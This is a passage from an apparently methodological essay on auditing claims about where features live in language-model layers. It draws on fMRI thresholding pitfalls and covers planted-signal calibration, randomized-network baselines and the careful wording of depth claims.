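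Schilling, Li and colleagues (2023) extended the result to touch and movement in *Whole-brain, gray and white matter time-locked functional signal changes*. Participants had their palms brushed, tapped their fingers or watched a flashing checkerboard in 30-second blocks separated by 30 seconds of rest, so any signal that followed the task repeated once a minute. The researchers averaged the signals of 12 people per task and measured the strength of this one-minute rhythm in 164 regions of grey matter, which contains most of the neurons' cell bodies, and in 22 pathways of white matter, the wiring between them. Compared with scans of people at rest, nearly all the regions and pathways showed a significant rhythm in every task, including regions with no expected role in that task.

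A similar analysis in *White and gray brain matter activity during pain in fibromyalgia patients* (2025) found significant activity during painful stimulation in 168 of 200 grey-matter regions in patients and 169 of 200 in healthy people. So widespread activity isn't limited to one task or one laboratory.

### Active does not mean involved

With enough data, a test can detect any effect that isn't exactly zero, and Cremers and colleagues doubt that any effect is exactly zero in an organ as densely connected as the brain. If they are right, the share of the brain detected as active will approach 100% as the data grow, whatever the task. Detecting activity in 95% of the brain therefore doesn't show that 95% of the brain helps to look at a checkerboard.

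The size of the response is more informative. In Schilling and colleagues' data, the strongest signals were still in the expected places, such as the visual areas at the back of the brain for the checkerboard. The data therefore still support the claim that these areas respond most, but contradict the claim that the others don't respond at all.

The signal may also come from something other than neural activity. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen, and Schilling and colleagues name "some form of vascular coupling between regions" as a possible explanation for the spread. If blood flow in one region affects flow in another, the second region's signal could track the timing of the task even if its neurons aren't involved. Changes in breathing or alertness could have the same effect if they vary in time with the task.

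Vascular spread can't explain every case of widespread activity. The mouse recordings in the previous section measured neurons directly, and signals related to movement and reward appeared in most regions. But those recordings come from a different species doing different tasks, so we can't use them to estimate how much of the human result comes from vascular spread.

Researchers also disagree about how well the blood signal, known as BOLD, tracks the energy that neurons use. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, reported that oxygen use changed in the opposite direction to the signal in about 40% of the voxels with a significant signal change. A reanalysis, *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, attributes most of these opposing changes to noise in the estimates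 of oxygen use. If the reanalysis is right, noise again created an apparent difference between brain areas.

A scan, like a probe, can't show whether the task depends on what it detects. That takes an intervention, such as temporarily disabling a brain region.

### Significant here, not significant there

Thresholded maps can also mislead readers who compare regions. Suppose a task raises activity by 2.5 units in region A and 1.5 units in region B, each with a standard error of 1. The increase is significant in A (p = 0.01) but not in B (p = 0.13), so only A appears on the map. Many readers would conclude that the task involves A but not B.

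Neuroscientists call this the imager's fallacy. The two p-values compare each region with zero, and a claim that the regions differ needs a test of the difference between them. If a and b are the two effects:

z = (a − b) / √(Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b))

With independent errors, z is 1 / 1.41 = 0.71, which gives p = 0.48, so there is no good evidence that the regions differ. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.45 and the same gap is significant (p = 0.025). Readers can't tell from the two separate p-values which case applies. Similarly, they can't tell whether two layers differ from a table that has a star next to layer 15 and none next to layer 25.

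The fallacy is especially tempting when one region is noisier than the other. *An Antidote to the Imager's Fallacy* (de Hollander, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of the substantia nigra, a small structure deep in the brain. Signals from such areas are noisier than signals from the cortex, so a real effect there can miss the cutoff.

### Areas in limbo

To make this uncertainty visible, de Hollander and colleagues add a third category to the usual map:

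1. Estimate the size of the effect in every voxel, along with its variance.
2. Apply the usual cutoff.
3. Among the voxels that pass, choose the least significant one as the comparison voxel.
4. Test whether each remaining voxel has a smaller effect than the comparison voxel, taking their shared noise into account. If the test finds no significant difference, the voxel is "in limbo".

A voxel in limbo is neither significantly active nor significantly less active than the comparison voxel. The researchers tried the method on an experiment in which people judged the direction of moving dots and had to focus on either speed or accuracy. These are the volumes at four cutoffs:

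| Cutoff (z) | Active (cm³) | In limbo (cm³) | Limbo relative to active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 60 | 813 | about 14 times |
| 3.1 | 14 | 61 | about 4 times |
| 3.7 | 5 | 93 | about 19 times |
| 4.1 | 1 | 188 | about 190 times |

The most lenient cutoff was common at the time, and an ordinary map would have left all 813 cm³ in limbo blank.

Making the cutoff stricter shrank the area in limbo at first, but then it grew again. At a cutoff of 4.1, the procedure picked a very different comparison voxel, whose noise was less closely related to that of the other voxels, which made differences harder to detect. The volume in limbo depends heavily on this single voxel, so I wouldn't use it to compare studies. Using the median active voxel instead would shrink the area in limbo, but de Hollander and colleagues point out that the remaining voxels might then not differ from the weaker active ones.

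They also warn against treating limbo as a sign of weak activity, since it means only that the data are inconclusive. The remaining voxels aren't necessarily inactive either. The data show that they respond less than the active ones, but showing that they don't respond at all would take more evidence.

### Fading instead of hiding

Brain maps need some threshold, because without one a figure can easily present noise as a discovery. In a well-known demonstration, researchers scanned a dead salmon and found apparently active voxels when they didn't correct for the number of tests. With the correction, they found none.

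Blanking out results below the cutoff discards information that later studies could use. Suppose 20 studies examine a region whose true effect is 1.5 standard errors in each. With a cutoff of 3.1, only about one of them will report the region, and reviewers who collect the reported locations will probably dismiss it as a fluke. Combining the full results of all 20 would give a z of about 6.7, which is very strong evidence of a real effect.

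This is one reason for NeuroVault, a public website where researchers share unthresholded maps. In *NeuroVault.org*, Gorgolewski, Varoquaux and colleagues (2015) describe the site and combine the full maps from only four studies of people stopping an action they had started to prepare. The combined map showed much the same active areas as earlier reviews of reported locations, plus a decrease in activity in the medial prefrontal cortex that those reviews had not found.

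In *Geometric constraints on human brain function*, Pang, Aquino and colleagues (2023) later analysed more than 10,000 maps from the site. They broke each map into patterns of different widths, as one can break a sound into low and high notes. Patterns with wavelengths over about 60 mm accounted for a large part of the activity. In a separate set of seven tasks, removing the broadest quarter of the patterns made reconstructions of the maps 40–60% less accurate, while removing the finest quarter reduced accuracy by only 2–4%.

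Researchers usually blur fMRI data before testing them, which can broaden a map, but Pang and colleagues found, using artificial data, that blurring couldn't account for the result. Averaging people whose active areas don't quite line up also broadens a map, so the pattern in any one person may be narrower.

Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, propose keeping the cutoff but still showing the voxels below it. Voxels above the cutoff appear in full colour with an outline, and those below it fade as their test statistic gets smaller. In one version, opacity below the cutoff is proportional to the square of the statistic, so a voxel whose statistic is half the cutoff has a quarter of the full opacity.

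In one example from Taylor and colleagues, the ordinary thresholded map shows a single active area on the right side of the brain, which suggests that only the right side responds. The faded map shows a weaker response in the matching area on the left. They also constructed maps that would look identical to the first after thresholding, including one with the opposite response on the left and one that looks like pure noise.

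Two of their other arguments show that cutoffs exaggerate disagreement, but it would take scans of new people to show that the faded areas are real. In a study of 47 people, leaving out one person lowered the number of active clusters by 25% in one case and raised it by 18% in another, while the faded maps hardly changed. When about 70 teams analysed the same scans, their yes-or-no conclusions often disagreed, although most of their full maps were similar. But removing one person leaves nearly all the data in place, and the 70 teams all started from the same data, so the noise stays largely the same along with the signal.

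One objection to faded maps is that readers will mistake noise for activity. Blurring makes this more likely because it turns even random noise into smooth blobs. Stelzer and colleagues calculate that after a typical amount of blurring, more than 90% of a voxel's signal comes from its neighbours.

Taylor and colleagues reply that the outlines still mark the results that passed the cutoff, and that showing the rest can expose noise as well as hide it. They scanned another salmon and published the faded map, including the area outside the fish and the estimated size of the effects. The pattern did not follow the fish's anatomy, and the estimated effects inside the fish were small. If one of the blobs had passed the cutoff by chance, an ordinary map would have shown only that blob.

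## How to audit a claim about depth

An auditor can find several of the errors described so far by checking the published numbers, without rerunning the model. The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, and the audit can stop as soon as the claim fails.

| Step | Error it catches | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List what the researchers examined at each layer, with which tool, how many candidates and what cutoff | Layers they skipped or examined less | Reading the methods and the code |
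| 2. Turn counts into rates with intervals, and mark unexamined layers as unknown | Counts that only reflect coverage, and blanks that look like zeros | Arithmetic |
| 3. Subsample the well-covered layers, so that every layer gets equal effort | High scores that come from having more candidates | Recomputing |
| 4. Plant a signal of known strength at each layer | A tool that works worse at some depths | Several extra runs of the analysis per layer |
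| 5. Vary the cutoff and the selection rule | A broad profile that looks like a narrow band | Recomputing, if the researchers kept all scores |
| 6. Run the same analysis on a control phenomenon and on networks with random weights | A peak that the method or the architecture produces for any target | One more sweep for the control, and 20 or more for the random networks |
| 7. Test the differences between layers, allowing for the choice of the best one | Noise that looks like a peak | Recomputing |
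| 8. Repeat on held-out data and a second model | Results that hold for one sample or one model | Up to a whole new study |

### Recounting the published results

Here is an audit with invented numbers. A paper about a 32-layer model reports that features for sarcasm are concentrated in the middle. The researchers had a language model read the texts that activate each SAE feature and rate the feature for sarcasm from 0 to 10. They counted every feature with a rating of at least 8. Of the 136 features they found, 120 (88%) are in layer 16. The auditor compiles this table from the methods section:

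| Layer | Features in the SAE | Features rated | Sarcasm features found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16,000 | 2,000, chosen at random | 10 |
| 16 | 16,000 | 16,000 | 120 |
| 24 | 16,000 | 2,000, chosen at random | 6 |
| The other 29 | no SAE | 0 | unknown |

The last row reduces the claim to a comparison of three layers. If the paper's plot shows zeros for the other 29 layers, the auditor should remove those points.

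Dividing the number of sarcasm features found at each layer by the number of features rated there gives 0.50% at layer 8, 0.75% at layer 16 and 0.30% at layer 24. Layer 16 had 12 times as many sarcasm features as layer 8 and 20 times as many as layer 24, but its rate is only 1.5 and 2.5 times as high.

To compare the layers at equal effort, the auditor draws 2,000 of layer 16's rated features at random, counts the sarcasm features among them, and repeats this many times. The count averages 15, and about 95% of draws give between 8 and 22. The ten sarcasm features found in layer 8 are within that range, but the six found in layer 24 are just below it.

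For simple counts like these, subsampling adds little information beyond the rates. It matters more for results that division can't correct, such as the highest score at each layer, which tends to rise with the number of candidates. The subsample must also follow the original selection rule. If the researchers had rated the 2,000 most active features at layers 8 and 24, the auditor would need the 2,000 most active at layer 16 too.

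### Planting a signal at each layer

The rates still assume that the rating method works equally well at all three layers. To test this, the auditor takes 200 features per layer that have nothing to do with sarcasm and raises their recorded activations on sarcastic texts by a fixed number of standard deviations. The rating model then gets these planted features mixed in with ordinary ones. Suppose it recognizes 50% of them at layer 8, 80% at layer 16 and 60% at layer 24. Dividing each rate by this sensitivity gives:

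| Layer | Rate found | Sensitivity | Corrected rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50% | 50% | 1.0% | 0.5–1.9% |
| 16 | 0.75% | 80% | 0.9% | 0.8–1.1% |
| 24 | 0.30% | 60% | 0.5% | 0.2–1.1% |
| The other 29 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Layer 16 no longer leads layer 8. The correction assumes no false alarms, which the auditor can check by reading the texts behind the 136 finds. It also assumes that real sarcasm features are about as strong as the planted ones. The auditor can plant signals of several strengths to see how much the result depends on this second assumption.

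Researchers can also plant information in the model itself. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) wrote new information into a small, known set of a model's weights and tested whether localization methods could find those weights. An auditor could write the same information into an early, a middle and a late layer, one at a time. A method that finds it only in the middle layer can't support a claim that the middle is special. Success in all three layers is less conclusive, because a model may store information differently when it learns through ordinary training.

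*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) gives an example of calibration with real numbers. The study isn't about depth, but the procedure would be the same at each layer. Truong took snapshots of small networks during training and computed 15 measurements of each, such as statistics of its weights. Truong then tested whether these measurements could identify a snapshot from another training run that would react in the same way to a change in training. For comparison, Truong made placebo versions by swapping the informative part of the measurements between runs. The real measurements improved the matches by 16.1%, but 30% of the placebos improved them as much.

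A null result can mean that there was no signal or that the test was too weak to detect it. To check, Truong added an artificial signal to the measurements at strengths from 0.25 to 4 standard deviations and reran the whole analysis each time. At 0.5 standard deviations, about 20% of placebos still did as well as the planted signal. At 1, fewer than 2% did, so the test could detect a signal of that strength.

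Truong concludes that low sensitivity is an unlikely explanation for the negative result, but makes no claim about signals that are weaker than the detection limit or take a different form. That limit was 0.710 on a common scale, almost eight times the matching component of the real measurements, which was 0.092. The test therefore rules out a strong signal, but it would probably have missed one as small as the real measurements seem to contain. A claim that a layer lacks a signal needs the same comparison between the smallest effect the test can detect and the size of effect that would matter.

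Sometimes a researcher can tell, without planting anything, that a test has no chance of succeeding. When Robbani patched one to three attention heads at the final token, the model's predicted survey answers didn't move. But even at best, this patch could have removed less than 2% of the total prediction error, so the failure doesn't show whether the model used those heads. When Robbani instead patched all 32 heads of layer 11, as described earlier, 59% of the predictions for groups defined by age and party moved in the right direction.

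### Changing the cutoff and the target

To vary the cutoff in the sarcasm study, the auditor also counts features with a rating of 6 or 7. Suppose this raises the finds to 14, 170 and 15. Layer 16's lead over layer 24 in the uncorrected rates then falls from 2.5 to 1.4 times, so part of the lead came from the strict cutoff. (The sensitivities in the table apply only to the original cutoff, so the auditor has to measure them again before correcting the new rates.)

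The next check is a control phenomenon, like the grammar that turned up in the same top layers of BERT as facts. The auditor could rate the same features for mentions of food. If food features also seem most common at layer 16, the peak isn't evidence of anything particular to sarcasm. The most useful control is one that researchers already know to be strongest at another depth, as grammar is in BERT.

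### Comparing with a network that has learned nothing

The randomized-network test gets its nickname from the dead salmon in the previous section. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put the fish in a scanner, showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. At p < 0.001, 16 of 8,064 voxels seemed to respond, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. Chance alone would produce about eight. When they corrected for the number of tests, no voxels remained significant, even at a lenient cutoff of p = 0.25.

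*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes networks with random weights as the salmon of AI research. They have the same architecture as the trained network but have learned nothing, so any structure that a method finds in them can't come from training. The null hypothesis is that the trained network's score is no higher than what the same method would get from random networks. The test works as follows:

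1. Choose a score, such as the accuracy of a probe at a given layer, and compute it for the trained network.
2. Replace the trained weights with random ones.
3. Repeat the entire analysis on the random network, including training a new probe.
4. Do this for B different sets of random weights.
5. Compute the p-value:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, p is 4/101, or 0.04.

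The paper applied the test, with 100 random networks each time, to three kinds of probe:

| What the probe reads | Model | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | all layers far better than guessing | no layer significantly better |
| Part of speech | BERT | best in the middle layers | only the middle layers significantly better |
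| Location of a named place | Pythia-160m | far better than guessing, even before the first layer | significantly better by the final layers |

The probe beat chance on sentiment even with a random network because the network still gives each word its own vector, and the probe read the average over all the words in a text. That average depends on which words the text contains, so the probe itself can learn that texts containing "awful" tend to be negative. Beating chance therefore doesn't show that BERT computes sentiment at any layer.

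BERT's layers may still add something. The probes used only 1,000 sentences, and BERT's lead over the random networks grew towards the later layers. A larger sample might have made that lead significant.

The part-of-speech result supports a more careful version of the usual claim about the middle layers. Training seems to add the most there, but the effect is much smaller than it looks when compared with guessing. According to the paper, the other layers also have the information, because much of it is already in the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and remains after passing through random layers.

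The result for places is harder to interpret. Here the test kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the layers. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates, and this fell to about 38% after all the random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the paper suggests that they gradually build a more coherent map. But because the random baseline falls with depth, a gap of about seven percentage points would appear even if the trained layers only passed on what was in the embeddings. The trained network's own score would have to rise with depth to show that deeper layers build something.

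### Limits of the randomized-network test

The number of random networks limits how low the p-value can go. With 100 networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099, which is low enough for a single layer chosen in advance. A Bonferroni correction for 12 layers requires a p-value of at most 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks. Recording only the best layer of each random network makes this correction unnecessary, as in the max-statistic test for attention heads.

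The extra work needed to test random networks depends on the tool. Random weights need no training, so probes mostly require forward passes and small classifiers. SAEs have to be trained again at every layer of each random network.

Trained networks also outscore random ones easily, and the paper calls removing such false findings a low bar. If a layer passes, training has raised the score there, but the depth profile may still be wrong. Suppose an SAE fails at layer 3 because a few huge activations dominate its training. A random network probably won't have those activations, so the test won't reveal the problem, but planting signals in the trained network would. The test is also hard to apply to patching studies, because a random network can't correctly complete "The Eiffel Tower is in", so a patch has no right answer to restore.

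*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other comparisons, which answer different questions:

- Randomizing the weights of a single block tests whether that block's training matters.
- Shuffling the labels shows how well the probe can do by luck.
- A partly trained version of the model shows whether the result depends on late training.
- Randomly rotating the activations tests whether individual neurons matter. It can't test a standard linear probe, which can learn the rotated version equally well.

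*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures how well a decoder can reconstruct a layer's input from its output. It compares the trained layer with a random one and with one trained jointly with the decoder. The jointly trained layer's score gives a rough upper limit, which shows whether a low score at some depth leaves room for improvement.

### Testing the difference and reaching a verdict

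In the sarcasm study, the corrected share of sarcasm features at layer 16 is 1.9 times that at layer 24 (95% interval 0.8 to 4.3) and 0.9 times that at layer 8 (95% interval 0.5 to 1.8). Both intervals include 1, so there is no good evidence that layer 16 differs from either layer. The evidence is weaker still because the researchers singled out layer 16 for having the most finds.

The claim that layer 16 has 12 or 20 times as many sarcasm features as the other two layers is wrong. It may still have a few times as many as layer 24, and nothing is known about the other 29 layers. If the current estimates are right, rating another 6,000 features at layer 24 would probably be enough to show that layer 24 has fewer than layer 16.

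Reporting the range of possible differences is much more informative than writing "not significant". Ferrara (2026) did this for another negative result in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, after altering the internal computation of eight language models and asking them whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, their answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing. An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore, put the models' advantage over guessing below 0.0015.

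Ferrara also showed that the experiment could have detected the ability. A model trained to report such changes correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs in a test with new alterations. In two of the ordinary models, a linear probe detected the changes from the activations with 75% and 95.8% accuracy.

Even this tight bound applies only to the yes-or-no answers. One model always gave the same answer, so its answers had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, but its stated confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

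If a difference between layers survives, the next step is to test it on data that wasn't used to choose the layer, and then on a second model. The second model needs its own tools. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained SAEs on one copy of Pythia-70m and applied them to copies trained from other random initializations. By the usual measure, 98% of the features matched between copies. Yet at every location tested inside the model, the transferred SAE reconstructed activations worse than simply predicting their mean. Similar information lay along different directions in each copy, and one fitted rotation per location nearly restored the SAE's performance. An auditor who reused the first model's SAE without this rotation could easily mistake the failure for missing features.

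### Sweeping on a limited budget

Researchers who can't afford every layer can start with a coarse sweep and add layers according to rules they fix beforehand. For a model with layers 0 to 79, the rules could be:

1. Measure every eighth layer from 0 to 72, and also layer 79. That makes 11 layers.
2. Measure all layers in the two gaps next to the highest score, up to 14 more.
3. Choose eight of the remaining 55 layers at random and measure those too.
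4. If any of the eight differs from a straight line between its measured neighbours by more than a set amount, measure all the layers.

This requires analysing 33 layers instead of 80 if nothing unexpected turns up. If the budget allows, extra points would be best placed in the first and last few layers, where neighbouring layers differed most in the checks on Pythia.

The random checks are necessary because the second rule applies only where the coarse sweep already found something. A band of five layers has a 3 in 8 chance of falling between the coarse points. If it does, and lies outside the two refined gaps, the random checks miss it 44% of the time, so the overall chance of missing it is about one in six. Even if all eight random layers look ordinary, around 16 of the 55 could still be unusual. The checks are good for showing that the coarse curve is wrong in general, but not for finding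 one odd layer.

Kramár and colleagues use random patches to calculate a limit on the size of missed effects, which is more informative than a pass or fail. They reverse the usual null hypothesis by assuming that an untested component has an effect of at least a given size, then look for the smallest size that the data reject. They also describe a search that patches components in blocks and then looks inside the blocks with the largest effects. This saves many runs when the components are layers, but if two layers in a block push the output in opposite directions, the block may show no effect and the search may skip it.

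Researchers should be careful with gradient estimates of whole-layer effects. McCann removed the six layers of a Pythia-70m model one at a time and compared the measured effects with estimates from attribution patching. The correlation was 0.05. With only six layers, the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.8, so this doesn't show that the estimates are worthless. But they were 10 to 100 times too small. These findings need not contradict the method's good results for heads and neurons, since replacing a whole layer is a much larger change.

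McCann recommends integrated gradients, which average the gradient over many steps between the two activations and had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured effect. A high correlation is expected, because with enough steps the method must mathematically reproduce that effect. It also took 32 steps per component. Patching a whole layer takes only one run per prompt, so measuring the effect directly is usually simpler for layer sweeps.

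Fixing the rules in advance also stops researchers from adjusting them to fit the results. McCann had set a limit of 0.0001 on how far a small trained model's behaviour could diverge from the algorithm it was supposed to carry out. The divergence was 1.74 times the limit, and McCann reported a near miss. Without the limit, McCann could easily have described the same number as close agreement.

### Wording the claim

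Most exaggerated depth claims need only a few more words to become accurate. Here are some examples:

| What the researchers did | What they can write |
|---|---|
| Examined one layer | "We found the feature at layer 16 and examined no other layers." |
| Found a reliable difference between three layers | "Among layers 8, 16 and 24, the signal was strongest at layer 16." |
| Found no reliable difference | "Layer 16 had between 0.8 and 4.3 times as many of these features as layer 24." |
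| Found nothing at one layer | "We found nothing at layer 24, where our test detects 60% of planted signals of this strength." |
| Swept every fourth layer and found the highest score at layer 16 | "The highest of the sampled layers was 16. We did not test layers 13 to 15 or 17 to 19." |

The phrase "among layers 8, 16 and 24" should also appear in the abstract and the figure caption, because many readers read only those parts. Figures can mark layers that were examined but gave no clear result, as brain maps can mark areas "in limbo", and can leave unexamined layers out of the curve.

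The verb in the claim also matters. "A linear probe can read the sentiment at layer 16" describes a measurement, but "the model processes sentiment at layer 16" adds a claim about what the model does, which probing alone doesn't test.

### Carrying information and using it

An audit of coverage cannot settle whether a layer that carries information also uses it. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) found a large gap between carrying information and using it in Llama-3.3-70B. The model had written conversations about planning research with partners who ranged from high-school student to professor but never stated their level. The researchers trained a probe at every fourth of the model's 80 layers to identify which of four levels the partner had. Probe accuracy peaked at 79% at layer 8, compared with 25% for guessing, and fell to near chance by layer 40.

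They then took pairs of conversations that differed only in one participant's expertise, and added the difference in activations to one of them at a given layer. The effect was the share of the difference that reached a probe at the last layer:

| Layer of the patch | Effect at the last layer |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.01 |
| 36 | 0.86 |
| 40 and later | above 0.90 |

An audit of only the probe results might have confirmed that the information is easiest to read around layer 8, but steering at that layer would have had almost no effect.

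Part of this rise comes from the design. A patch at the last layer must have an effect of about 1, and a patch close to it leaves few layers that could overwrite the change. Later layers may also recompute the partner's expertise from the conversation, which would undo an early patch. The results show that changing the most readable activation hardly affects the output, and patches there left the five most likely next words almost unchanged, but for these reasons they don't show that the model ignores everything it computes in its early layers. The experiment covered only one model and 28 conversations, all written by a version of that model.

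Interventions can be ambiguous too, as an example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Suppose A is in an early layer and B in a late one. Setting just one of them to 0 never changes the output, because the other still has a copy of X. A researcher who tested both layers this way, with complete coverage and no noise, could conclude that neither matters. But if X is 0, setting either one to 1 changes the output to 1, which shows that the output depends on both.
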